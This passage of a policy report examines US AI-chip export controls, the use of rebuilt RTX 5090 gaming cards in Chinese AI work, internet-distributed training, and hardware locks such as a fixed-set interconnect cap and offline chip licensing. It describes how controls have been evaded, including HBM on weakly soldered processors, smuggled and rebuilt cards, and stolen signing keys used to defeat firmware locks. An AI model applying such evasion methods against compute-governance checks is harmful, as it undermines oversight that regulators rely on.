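Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. BIS expected only about 100 more license applications a year. The number of chips that arrive also depends on Beijing, which has reportedly tied some approvals to purchases of Chinese chips in a ratio of 70 to 30.

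### The control on HBM

A company that cannot buy a foreign AI chip can try to build its own, but it still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's supply. BIS restricted HBM exports in December 2024 as part of a package that CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes as continuing the effort to keep advanced AI chips from China.

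The control, paragraph 3A090.c, applies to memory devices with a memory bandwidth density (bandwidth divided by area) above 2 GB/s per square millimeter. Each of the five HBM stacks on an H100 supplies 670 GB/s from about 110 square millimeters, a density of about 6. Each of the sixteen GDDR7 chips on an RTX 5090 supplies 112 GB/s from a package of about 168 square millimeters, a density of 0.7. The limit separates gaming hardware from data center hardware by a wide margin, which is unusual for a technical limit.

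However, the control does not apply to HBM that a manufacturer has packaged with a processor, as long as the package's main function is processing. Whether those products need a license depends on the rules for the processor. Without this exclusion, every chip with HBM would have needed a license for its memory, including scientific and networking chips far below the TPP limits. The exclusion also let Nvidia keep shipping H20s to China with 96 GB of HBM each, although a Chinese chip designer could not buy the same stacks separately.

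Smugglers and middlemen also saw a way to use the exclusion. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that suppliers were attaching HBM to cheap processors with weak solder so that buyers in China could remove the memory and use it in Huawei's AI chips. BIS can argue that such products fail the requirement that processing be the package's main function, but someone has to examine the packages to detect them.

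### Ning and Wentzlaff's alternative

In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), two computer architects at Princeton, studied how the rules affect chip design and whether better rules are possible. They first identified the parts of a design restricted by the limits on TPP, device bandwidth and performance density. They then searched many possible compliant designs for those that run language models best.

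Such a search relies on software that predicts a chip's performance before anyone builds it. Both had earlier worked on one such tool, LLMCompass, introduced in *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2023). The designer describes a chip's computing units and memory, and the tool estimates how quickly the chip would run a model.

The best compliant designs were predicted to process prompts 4% faster and generate text 27% faster than the restricted chip used as a baseline. The smaller gain in prompt processing makes sense because that step depends mostly on arithmetic, which TPP caps, while text generation depends mostly on memory. These designs exist only on paper, but the H20, a manufactured chip, had already shown the same pattern, with a much larger sacrifice in prompt processing speed.

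Ning's doctoral thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (2025), adds that the current rules seem counterintuitive to chip designers, who normally try to make a chip as small as they can for a given performance. The performance density test instead rewards them for making it larger.

Ning and Wentzlaff propose basing the rules on a chip's architecture, or how its computing units, memory and connections fit together. A regulator would choose a workload to limit, identify the architectural features that determine performance on it, and limit those features as well as TPP. Chips with the same TPP vary widely in how fast they run a model. In the best case, adding the right limits made the range of speeds 42.4 times narrower than limiting TPP alone. This suggests that a regulator could predict a chip's performance much more accurately than BIS can now.

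They also claim that, for gaming hardware, architectural features could replace the marketing test, so BIS would no longer have to determine whether a company intended a chip for data centers. They further claim that a policy could steer manufacturers toward gaming chips that are inherently weak at AI, regardless of who buys them or how they are marketed.

### Whether a gaming chip can be bad at AI

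The AD104 chip, which Nvidia uses in both the RTX 4070 Ti and the L4 server card, is a hard case for the first claim. The gaming card has more memory bandwidth than the server card (504 GB/s against 300), so a bandwidth limit low enough to catch the L4 would also catch the gaming card. A limit on memory size would separate these two, since the gaming card has 12 GB and the L4 has 24, but the RTX 4090, also a gaming card, has 24 GB too. An architectural test would probably no longer control the L4, because it is not very good at running large models. That may well be sensible, but the test would then separate strong AI chips from weak ones, while the present rules separate data center chips from all others.

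As for the second claim, any such redesign would take something away from gamers. Weaker tensor cores would affect games that use them to fill in detail and generate frames. Less memory would hurt people who play at high resolutions with detailed textures, and those who use gaming cards for film effects or 3D modeling. Lower bandwidth might hurt gamers least, because a larger cache on the processor can partly make up for it in games. Language models benefit less from the cache because their weights are far too large to fit in it. All of these changes would hurt students and hobbyists who run AI models at home, who are among the ordinary buyers a good rule should leave alone.

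AI developers would also adapt. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the data a chip has to read by three quarters. At 4 bits, the RTX 5090 D V2 could generate up to 336 tokens a second with the eight-billion-weight model, three times the ceiling of an unrestricted RTX 5090 at 16 bits. Many models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the network into sections and uses only a few for each token. These models need a lot of memory but read only a small part of it at each step.

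*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) proposes an AI chip with much less arithmetic than a data center GPU, a large amount of ordinary DRAM and deliberately modest bandwidth. It would serve small groups of users cheaply, though each user would get slower answers. It would also avoid HBM and the advanced packaging that HBM requires, both of which are in short supply. Such a chip could fall below every limit on TPP and bandwidth and still run very large models. To catch it, a regulator would have to limit memory size, but gamers and 3D artists also want large memories.

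It is also unclear who would choose the features and numbers. Architectural limits would be harder to follow than entry 3A090, which BIS has already simplified once. They would also depend on details that manufacturers do not usually publish. An outsider can work out TPP from a data sheet but could not check a claim about a processor's internal layout. A new GPU takes several years to design, while the methods for running AI models change within months, so a chip designed to run today's models poorly might run the models in use at its release quite well.

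None of this rules out architectural limits on data center chips, since rules for those chips don't have to protect gamers. The January 2026 rule is already a simple version of this approach, because it sets separate figures for arithmetic and memory.

### Is it worth chasing thresholds?

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that no hardware threshold will work for long. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. According to Tencent's documentation, the company trained the model on H20s. The model matched or beat leading open models of the time on several tests.

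Gupta and colleagues examined the training code for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model. Tencent used a 16-bit number format to save memory and time, and a Microsoft software library that divides the model's weights and corrections among many GPUs. The code also showed eight GPUs in each server and fast links between servers, which suggests a data center. Gupta and colleagues could narrow the hardware down to recent Nvidia data center chips from the code alone, but they had to rely on Tencent's own statement to identify the chip as the H20.

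In their view, the cycle will continue as long as it is profitable. They cite an estimate of $33.31 billion for China's gaming hardware market at the end of 2023. Manufacturers will keep making chips slightly below each limit to serve that market, and AI companies will buy those chips too. Lowering the TPP limit until it covered everything would cost American companies heavily, and Chinese companies would still have stockpiles, smuggled chips and better software. Instead of more limits, they suggest that the US government identify the harmful uses of AI it is concerned about and run its own training on restricted hardware to learn what a rival could achieve.

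The H20 is weaker support for this than it first appears. According to the paper, the chip has three quarters of the H100's performance, but at the precision Tencent used, its peak arithmetic rate is only 15% of the H100's. Tencent would have needed almost seven H20s, drawing nearly four times as much power, to match the peak rate of one H100. The paper shows that Tencent could train a good model on H20s, but not how much the limit slowed it down, because it does not give the number of chips, the length of the training run or its cost. The H20 also had fast memory and full-speed links because the 2023 rule did not restrict them, so its success is at least partly evidence that BIS had limited the wrong things.

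Supporters of the controls answer that a limit companies can partly evade is still useful if it makes computing more expensive. The IFP estimated in 2025 that the United States had about five times as much AI supercomputing capacity as China, and noted that Chinese technology firms repeatedly named the shortage of chips as their greatest bottleneck. The estimate reflects all the controls together, including those on chipmaking equipment, and the United States would probably have had a lead without them. It is good evidence that computing power is scarce in China, but much weaker evidence that any particular limit on memory or interconnect caused the scarcity.

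## What consumer graphics cards can do in machine learning

The exemption for gaming cards weakens the chip controls only to the extent that those cards can do a data center chip's work. In 2024 IAPS tried to measure this by estimating how much computing power China could gain from a stockpile of gaming cards. By then, workshops in China were already rebuilding such cards for AI work, and they have since moved on to the RTX 5090. Researchers have also trained language models on cards in many places connected only by the internet.

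### The stockpiling study

IAPS simulated a "stockpiler", one or more Chinese actors who buy as many high-end gaming cards as they can through 2035. It ran three scenarios:

- **Baseline:** The stockpiler imports cards legally and avoids provoking stricter controls. IAPS considered this likely if the limits on Chinese chipmaking mostly worked and policy on gaming cards stayed much the same.
- **Massive investment:** The stockpiler spends heavily on legal imports and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS found this implausible, because BIS would probably react, and treated it as an upper bound.
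- **Improved enforcement:** The stockpiler can buy fewer cards legally and has to get others through illicit trade.

A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, over ten years. IAPS estimated that better policy and enforcement could reduce that number by about two thirds.

It also estimated that data center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. But a high-end gaming card cost less than a tenth as much, so it still provided more training per dollar, before counting electricity and buildings. After interviewing experts in distributed computing, IAPS judged that the practical obstacles, such as driver software and the size of the cards, were manageable with a lot of engineering.

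Such a stockpile of gaming cards would have been enough to replicate OpenAI's GPT-4 quickly. Within five years it could have supplied as much computing as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. But it would not have let China keep up with the leading developers, and it would have amounted to a fifth or less of the computing power from China's own AI chips. IAPS therefore thought the outcome depended mainly on those chips. If China could make plenty of them and build good software, few companies would use gaming cards for long.

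IAPS recommended that BIS keep the data center test for now, monitor where gaming cards go, and deny license exceptions to listed companies and their close associates. It also recommended that BIS deny exceptions for any future gaming card highly suitable for large AI jobs and require exporters to check their customers properly. IAPS asked Congress to raise BIS's budget from $191 million to $223 million.

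It advised manufacturers to void the warranty and withdraw support for gaming cards used in data centers, avoid risky distributors, and make gaming cards more distinct from server products. The warranty idea now looks weak, because a workshop that has already taken a card apart does not expect Nvidia to repair it.

### What has changed since 2024

The price advantage has shrunk the most. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, but by September 2026 the cheapest American listings were over $5,000, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). A month later, custom versions started at $8,500 and Nvidia had reportedly stopped making the card, according to Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026), which summarizes a Tom's Hardware report.

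At $8,500, the card provides about 1.2 to 1.5 times as much FP16 computing per dollar as an H100 at 2023 prices. With the 32-bit accumulation that training normally uses, the H100 provides about 34% to 61% more computing per dollar than the card. This comparison is rough because H100 prices have also changed since 2023, but the old advantage of three to six times no longer holds.

Two of the three scenarios assumed that the best gaming cards could be imported legally, and that assumption has also failed. Nvidia instead sold slower versions in China, and the April 2025 letters then stopped sales of one of them. Events have come closest to the third scenario, in which the stockpiler has limited legal access and turns to illicit trade.

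IAPS also assumed that Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced data center chips. Since January 2026 they have been able to buy H200s if BIS approves each application. They can also buy workstation cards that comply with the rules. Weimob, a Chinese commerce and marketing company, plans a cluster of about 5,000 RTX PRO 5500 cards and intends to rent out spare capacity, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026). A company that can openly order 5,000 such cards has little reason to seek gaming cards unless the legal workstation cards run short.

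IAPS had warned that Nvidia might stop limiting the AI performance of its lesser cards if they became its only way into the Chinese market. Compliant chips may already account for much of the trade. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* relays a claim that they have flooded the market.

The forecast of a widening gap has held up better. The TPP of Nvidia's top gaming card grew about 28% a year between the RTX 3090 and the RTX 5090. If that rate continues and data center chips improve by 36% a year, as Epoch AI estimated, a threefold gap in 2025 would grow to 5.5-fold by 2035, close to the IAPS figure. At the 62% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's data center line, the gap would be more than thirtyfold. The newest data center chips are already further ahead than IAPS expected. Nvidia's B200, from the same generation as the RTX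 5090, has a dense FP16 rate of 2,250 teraFLOPS, more than five times the card's higher rate of 419.

### Rebuilding a gaming card for a server

Many RTX 5090s need a slimmer cooler to fit well in a server. Spider's Web's *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (2026) describes footage, released by the website HKEPC, of Chinese workshops that rebuild the whole card. Workers remove the cooler, desolder the GB202 processor and its GDDR7 memory, move them to a new circuit board, and fit a blower only two slots wide. The footage shows cards from Asus, Gigabyte and PNY as well as Nvidia's Founders Edition.

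The practice was at least a year old by then. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* covered a video of a similar production line with stacks of unopened retail boxes. Nvidia does not sell the full RTX 5090 in China, so smugglers probably supplied many of these cards.

Some workshops also add memory. Liu explains in *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules turn Nvidia RTX 4090 24GB* how technicians double the RTX 4090's memory to 48 GB. The new board has room for memory modules on both sides, and each pair of modules shares one connection to the processor. The card can hold a model twice as large, but it reads memory no faster because it has the same number of connections.

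Sellers now advertise RTX 5090s with 96 GB of memory, but at least one offer is doubtful. A Shenzhen company listed such a card on Alibaba for $3,888, 35% less than an ordinary RTX 5090 cost in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba*. To make one, a workshop would normally have to buy an RTX 5090 and then pay for three times the memory. Gerke's *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht* also questioned the price and specifications.

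Another 96 GB card appeared in November in a computer listed on the Chinese marketplace Goofish. HardverFokusz.hu's *96 GB memóriás RTX 5090 tűnt fel Kínában* (2026) reports that it has 16 memory modules of 3 GB each. Those add up to only 48 GB, so if the 96 GB claim is true, another 16 modules must be on the back of the board. That is plausible, because the card reportedly uses the design of the RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q, which has the same processor and 96 GB. The workstation card costs at least €16,500, which gives workshops a strong incentive to imitate it.

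However much memory a workshop adds, several weaknesses remain:

- The card still has only its PCIe slot and no NVLink.
- The GB202 has circuits for GDDR7 and cannot use HBM. Bandwidth stays at 1,792 GB/s unless someone fits faster GDDR7 modules.
- The tensor cores are the same, so TPP does not change. A rule based on TPP or memory bandwidth would treat the rebuilt card just like the original.

Nobody outside the trade knows how many cards these workshops convert. Nguyễn (2026) reports hundreds in *Hàng trăm card RTX 5090 bị tháo lấy chip*. According to Fox and Lion, Tom's Hardware estimated thousands a day by extrapolating from the leaked footage.

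A thousand cards a day would be 365,000 a year, which would match about 77,000 H100s in training arithmetic. Three hundred a week would match only about 3,300. The higher rate would be hard to sustain if Nvidia has stopped production. HardverFokusz.hu reports that MSI is raising prices across its RTX 50 range, by up to $1,200 for the RTX 5080, but conversions are not the only possible cause, so the increases do not show which rate is right.

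There is firmer evidence that Chinese data centers have used modified gaming cards. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* reports that in 2025 some of them held large stocks of the 48 GB RTX 4090 D and were refurbishing and reselling the cards for up to $5,500 each. They had more capacity than they could rent out profitably, so at least some of the cards were doing little AI work. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), whose reporters traveled through Asia, also shows independent repair shops that salvage parts from dead GPUs and modify them by hand, so the trade includes small workshops as well as production lines.

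### How many RTX 5090s replace 1,000 H100s

What consumer graphics cards can do in machine learning depends on which property of the chip limits the job. The table uses Nvidia's dense rates and maximum power ratings, and excludes power for cooling and the rest of the server.

| | H100 SXM | RTX 5090 | Cards needed to match 1,000 H100s | Power for those cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 rate, 32-bit totals | 989 teraFLOPS | 209.5 teraFLOPS | 4,721 | 2.71 MW |
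| FP16 rate, 16-bit totals | 989 teraFLOPS | 419 teraFLOPS | 2,361 | 1.36 MW |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 1,870 | 1.08 MW |
| Memory size | 80 GB | 32 GB | 2,500 | 1.44 MW |
| Maximum power | 700 watts | 575 watts | 1,217 | 0.70 MW |

For training, a buyer usually needs 4,721 cards to match 1,000 H100s. The cards draw almost four times as much power as the H100s and fill 591 eight-card servers instead of 125. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra two megawatts cost about $1.4 million a year. Weak links between the cards would increase the number needed.

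Generating text for a few users depends more on memory bandwidth, and 1,870 cards match the bandwidth of 1,000 H100s. If power is the constraint, a site built for 1,000 H100s could run 1,217 cards, which would have 65% of the H100s' memory bandwidth but only about a quarter of their computing speed for training.

Now that the card's price has risen to $8,500, using it can still be cheaper than using H100s for inference, but no longer for training. A set of 4,721 cards cost $9.4 million at the launch price and costs about $40 million at $8,500 each, compared with $25 million to $30 million for 1,000 H100s in 2023. The 1,870 cards that match the H100s' bandwidth cost about $16 million even at the higher price.

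### Training over the internet

The lack of NVLink matters much less if software can train a model over home internet connections. This is difficult because ordinary training sends so much data between chips. When eight chips train an eight-billion-weight model this way, each sends 28 GB after every step, which would take almost 19 minutes over a connection of 200 megabits per second.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a system that avoids most of this traffic. It divides the model's layers into seven stages, and each participant holds one. The model's design makes the signals between stages about a hundred times smaller than usual. Participants with copies of the same stage average a random 5% of their weights every 20 steps, rather than combining their corrections after every step, and they keep training while the data travels. If someone disconnects, the system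 sends the work to another participant.

The company behind it, Pluralis Research, used the system in May and June 2026 to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens. The run took 40 days and used 330 contributor machines, with about 60 connected at a time. It processed about 170,000 tokens a second. Per unit of peak computing power, it processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster.

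Avraham and colleagues are generous in describing the contributors' hardware as predominantly consumer GPUs. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 made up 55% of the contributor machines over the whole run, but only about 40% of those connected by late June, when the L40S, a data center card, had become the most common model. Pluralis also ran the first and last stages on its own machines and kept four more in each middle stage, for a total of 44.

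The run was also small. About 26 H100s would have processed tokens just as fast at the efficiency of the H100 cluster. Pluralis-8B took about 3 × 10²² operations to train, while Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for its largest Llama 3 model, more than a thousand times as many.

The largest model in this group was trained on data center chips. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed at once, and each was expected to have at least eight B200s. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed corrections. On a set of standard tests, the model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as much text.

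This run would have been hard to do on gaming cards because of their limited memory. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight to store the weights, the corrections and the running averages that guide each adjustment. A 72-billion-weight model therefore needs about 1,150 GB, and every participant had to hold all of it. Eight B200s have roughly 1,440 GB, while eight RTX 5090s have 256 GB.

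Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, reduced that burden by using a mixture-of-experts model and having each machine train only some of the experts. They trained a model of two billion weights on 16 separate 48 GB GPUs, and it performed about as well as conventionally trained models with similar computing budgets. No unmodified GeForce card has 48 GB, but a rebuilt RTX 4090 does.

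| Run | Weights | Hardware | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | Mixed gaming, workstation and L40S cards | 63% of an H100 cluster's tokens per unit of peak computing |
| Zhang and colleagues' smallest model | 2 billion | 16 GPUs with 48 GB each | No comparable figure |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | 82.1% of time spent computing |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 groups of at least eight B200s | 94.5% of time spent computing |

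The percentages in the last column measure different things. Covenant-72B's 94.5% excludes time spent waiting for the network, but the chips could still have run well below their peak rate while computing. Pluralis's 63% covers every kind of loss relative to a well-run cluster.

Completing a training run over the internet also doesn't guarantee a good model. Lidin and colleagues tested an early version of Psyche Consilience, another model trained over the internet, which has 40 billion weights. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, while Covenant-72B scored 67.1%.

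These methods may matter most inside a single building. A company with thousands of gaming cards could use the same compression over ordinary network cables, which are far faster than home connections. It would still be limited by the cards' slower arithmetic and smaller memory. Spreading a run across many sites also makes it harder to detect with a rule that counts chips in one place.

### Running large models at home

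A model runs well on a card only if its weights fit in the card's memory, with room left for the text it is processing. D-Central's *AI GPU Database*, a guide for people who run models at home, therefore lists each card's memory size.

At 4 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 35 GB, slightly more than an RTX 5090 can hold in memory. Two cards can run it if each holds half the layers. The first card sends the second about 16 kilobytes per token, which a PCIe slot can easily handle. Only one card works at a time, so the pair is no faster than a single card with enough memory would be. Memory bandwidth limits them to about 51 tokens a second, several times as fast as most people read.

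The largest open-weight models, which anyone can download, need more hardware. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 336 GB at 4 bits each. Storing them would take eleven ordinary RTX 5090s, which can together draw over 6 kilowatts, but only four cards with 96 GB each. Because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only 37 billion weights for each token, so memory bandwidth still allows up to about 97 tokens a second. Adding memory to a card therefore helps inference more than one would expect from its unchanged bandwidth.

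The same model can also run without a gaming card. Apple's 2025 Mac Studio came with up to 512 GB of memory that its processor could read at 819 GB/s, enough for about 44 tokens a second. It handles long prompts slowly because it has much less arithmetic capacity than an RTX 5090. That lower capacity also puts its processor far below the TPP limits in entry 3A090, so a stricter rule for gaming cards would still leave the Mac Studio uncontrolled.

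### Frontier training, smaller jobs and inference

Gaming cards are poorly suited to training the most advanced models. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta used 16,384 H100s for its largest Llama 3 model and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. It would take about 77,000 RTX 5090s to match that cluster's arithmetic throughput, and the cards alone would draw 44 megawatts. If each card failed as often as an H100, failures would interrupt the run about every 40 minutes. That model dates from 2024, and leading developers now use much better chips. The IAPS conclusion that a stockpile would fall short of the frontier therefore still holds, and higher card prices have strengthened it.

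Consumer graphics cards are powerful enough for smaller training runs. About 120 RTX 5090s in one building have the same peak training rate as 26 H100s, so a university or a modest-sized company could use them to train a model like Pluralis-8B in a couple of months. Controls on gaming cards would have to be extremely strict to prevent that.

Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new task, needs even less. Adjusting every weight of an eight-billion-weight model takes about 128 GB, or at least four cards. But developers can store the original weights at 4 bits each, keep them fixed, and train a small set of additional weights. Dettmers and colleagues showed in 2023 that this method, QLoRA, could fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model on a single 48 GB GPU. A rebuilt RTX 4090 has that much memory, and anyone with such a card can start from an open-weight model that cost its developer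 millions of dollars to train.

The exemption for consumer cards weakens the controls most for inference. A company can serve each user from one card or a small group of cards, so it does not need fast links between all its cards, and it can add more as demand grows. Data center chips remain better for long prompts and for serving many people at once. But IFP's argument that inference now helps developers improve their models applies to gaming cards as well as the H20. A developer could use RTX 5090s to generate practice problems and solutions for a new model while using its scarcer data center chips for training.

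## Technical locks that keep consumer hardware out of AI clusters

Export law gives governments little control over a graphics card once a buyer has it, but the card's maker keeps some control. Nvidia writes the software that runs its cards, decides which circuits work at full speed, and could in principle build a chip that stops working without permission. Each of these powers could help keep gaming cards out of AI clusters, though they differ greatly in strength.

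### Contract terms and product design

The weakest lock is a contract. Nvidia's license for its GeForce drivers, the software that lets a computer use a gaming card, forbids use in data centers except for blockchain processing such as cryptocurrency mining. Nvidia added the clause in late 2017 and said it did not mean to stop researchers who used gaming cards on a smaller scale. Nvidia did not define "data center", so a university with forty cards in a server room had to guess whether the ban applied.

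The clause deters large cloud companies, which depend on Nvidia for chips and support, but it does little to deter anyone else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions customers who bought large numbers of gaming GPUs and connected them for AI training in breach of Nvidia's terms. To enforce the terms, Nvidia would have to find such customers and sue them.

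Buyers can't easily ignore limits built into a product. The GA102 chip reaches about 150 teraFLOPS at FP16 with 32-bit accumulation in the A40, a data center card, but only 71 in the GeForce RTX 3090, because Nvidia halves the gaming card's rate in that mode. Nvidia has also dropped features from its gaming line, such as the NVLink connector for joining two cards, which the RTX 3090 had and the RTX 4090 lacks. These limits affect honest users too. A student who trains a small model on an RTX 3090 gets about half the speed the chip could reach.

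How long such a limit lasts depends on whether the maker puts it in the processor, the board or the software. Workshops can change the cooler and memory on the board, but they cannot add NVLink to a processor that lacks the circuits for it. Software limits are the easiest to undo, because one person can write the change and everyone else can download it. In April 2024 tiny corp, an American company that builds AI computers from gaming cards, published a modified version of Nvidia's open-source Linux driver that let RTX 4090s exchange data directly, which Nvidia's own driver did not allow.

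### The 2021 mining limiter

In February 2021 Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a gaming card designed to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed. Miners had been buying so many gaming cards that gamers could not find them. Nvidia also announced a separate line of cards for miners, so the limit protected sales of those cards as well as the supply for gamers.

Miners compete by running guesses through a fixed calculation until one gives a winning result. In Ethereum's version, each guess took 64 reads of 128 bytes from scattered places in a table of more than 4 GB. That is about 8 kilobytes per guess, so an RTX 3060, which reads 360 GB per second, could make at most about 44 million guesses a second. Few other programs read memory so regularly for hours. Nvidia said its driver detected specific attributes of the Ethereum algorithm, but did not publish which ones. It also said the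 driver, chip and firmware (the low-level software stored on the card) checked one another to stop anyone from removing the limiter.

It did not hold for long:

- **March 2021:** Nvidia itself released a test driver without the limiter, about three weeks after the card went on sale.
- **May 2021:** Nvidia introduced a revised RTX 3060 that did not work with that driver, and added the limiter to new versions of three faster cards.
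- **August 2021:** The mining program NBMiner recovered about 70% of full speed.
- **May 2022:** The mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed.
- **September 2022:** Ethereum stopped using mining altogether.

On the revised cards, the full limit lasted about three months and a weaker one for about nine more.

AI workloads would be harder for a limiter to recognize than Ethereum mining. Ethereum miners all had to run the same published algorithm, whereas AI developers write their own code and can change the number format or the order of the work. Games also run neural networks on the same tensor cores. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites software that identifies AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software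 against developers who disguise their work. Even if a limiter misjudged only 1% of ten million gaming cards, it would slow down 100,000 customers.

But the mining episode is weaker evidence about locks that do not need to recognize a workload. A maker can limit how many chips work together, or how long a chip runs, without knowing what the chip is computing. Limiting the links between cards would have done little to stop mining, because each card can mine almost independently, but large training runs depend on those links.

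### The government's request and the fixed set

When the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote its chip rule in October 2023, it asked the public for technical solutions that would let it exempt chips from entries 3A090 and 4A090. It wanted hardware that could train small and medium models but could not be combined in the numbers needed for the largest ones. It asked for specific designs that would be hard to circumvent, and for comments on their cost, timing and likely demand.

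The bureau's own example was a product containing up to 256 AI chips, together with central processors and network cards. These would communicate freely with one another, but at no more than 1 GB/s with anything outside, in at least one direction. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND replied in 2024 with a paper on two designs. One, the fixed set, develops this example. In outline, it works like this:

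1. The maker stores a secret key in a tamper-resistant part of each device and approves a list of devices that belong together.
2. When the system starts, each device proves its identity with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of the secret key can produce but that others can check.
3. Devices on the list exchange data at full speed.
4. Traffic with any other device stays below the cap.

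Running at 40% of their peak rate, 256 H100s could do the arithmetic for training Pluralis-8B, which Pluralis trained over the internet, in three or four days. They would need about twelve years for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. 256 B200s would need about five years for the same model, so the government would have to lower the permitted number of chips as chips improved.

Training methods that need little communication, like the one Pluralis used, are a bigger problem. A home connection of 200 megabits per second carries a fortieth of the traffic that the 1 GB/s cap allows. A company with many fixed sets could treat each one as a participant in one large run. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international way to pause AI development, warns in a passage quoted by Ansari that the long-term usefulness of networking limits is "increasingly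 questionable".

The main drawback for an honest owner is lost flexibility. At the rate Meta reported for its Llama 3 cluster, a set of 256 chips would have an unexpected interruption about every eight days. Whenever the cause was a broken chip, the owner would need approval for the replacement. The bureau's example does not specify who would approve the list. The approver's key would be the most valuable one to steal, because a thief could use it to approve sets of any size. An attacker who broke into one device and extracted that device's key could also make another device impersonate it, and a flaw in the firmware might let devices skip the check.

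In a gaming computer, the set would have to include the whole machine. A graphics card needs its fast PCIe slot to load game data, so the cap would have to apply to the computer's network connection. Gamers would hardly notice, because a one-gigabit home connection carries only 0.125 GB/s. But they buy cards separately, move them between computers and resell them, and every move would need a new approval. The lock would also do little to limit inference, because each card can serve users on its own.

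### Offline licensing

RAND's other design, offline licensing, limits how long a chip can run instead of what it connects to. A smuggled chip would stop being useful when its license ran out, even if it worked alone. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a simple version that a maker could deliver as a firmware update:

1. The owner sends the chip's identity number to a regulator. An email would do, so the chip itself can stay off the internet.
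2. The regulator checks the owner and signs a license, a small file that contains the chip's identity number, a serial number and the number of clock cycles the chip may run.
3. The chip checks the signature and the identity number, confirms that it has not used the license before, and records the serial number permanently.
4. The chip counts down the cycles as it runs. At zero it looks for another license, and if there is none it stops computing.

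Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, enough to run a 1.8-gigahertz chip for just over six days. In RAND's version, according to Ansari, a chip without a license would slow to 1% of its performance instead of stopping, which for an H100 is about 10 teraFLOPS at FP16. RAND compared the idea to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features on Intel's server processors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes counting arithmetic operations instead of cycles, so that a regulator could cap the size of a training run. Petrie prefers cycles because every AI chip can count them.

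Petrie considers the burden acceptable because most AI chips belong to large companies that can automate the paperwork. Gamers would find it harder to manage. In the simplest version, a chip loses the rest of its license when it powers off, and its permanent memory may hold records of only tens or hundreds of licenses. If a card could record 100, a gamer who turned off the computer every night would run out in just over three months. A data center that never switched its chips off could make 100 licenses last five years if each one covered about 18 days. Longer licenses would use less memory over a chip's life but also give smugglers more time.

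This scheme depends on two signing keys, the regulator's for licenses and the maker's for firmware. Anyone who stole either could defeat it. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each license, perhaps two thirds of an approved group, and keeping license decisions away from chipmakers, who have a conflict of interest. Theft is a real risk, as a breach at Nvidia showed in February 2022. The hacking group Lapsus$ broke in, demanded that Nvidia remove the mining limiter, and leaked two expired certificates that the company had used to sign software. Criminals soon used them to make malware look like Nvidia software.

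A mistake in an official update could be just as damaging. If a signed version of the firmware had a security flaw, the owner of a chip that had never been updated past that version could exploit the flaw indefinitely. To prevent owners from going back to old versions, the chip has to keep a permanent record of the oldest version it will accept. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 can do this.

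Someone with physical access could instead interfere with the counter or the circuit that halts the chip. Petrie accepts that a firmware lock is vulnerable to this but expects the attack to be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. A workshop could also escape a lock in a separate component by moving the processor to a new board, but a lock inside the processor would move with it.

### Flexible hardware guarantees

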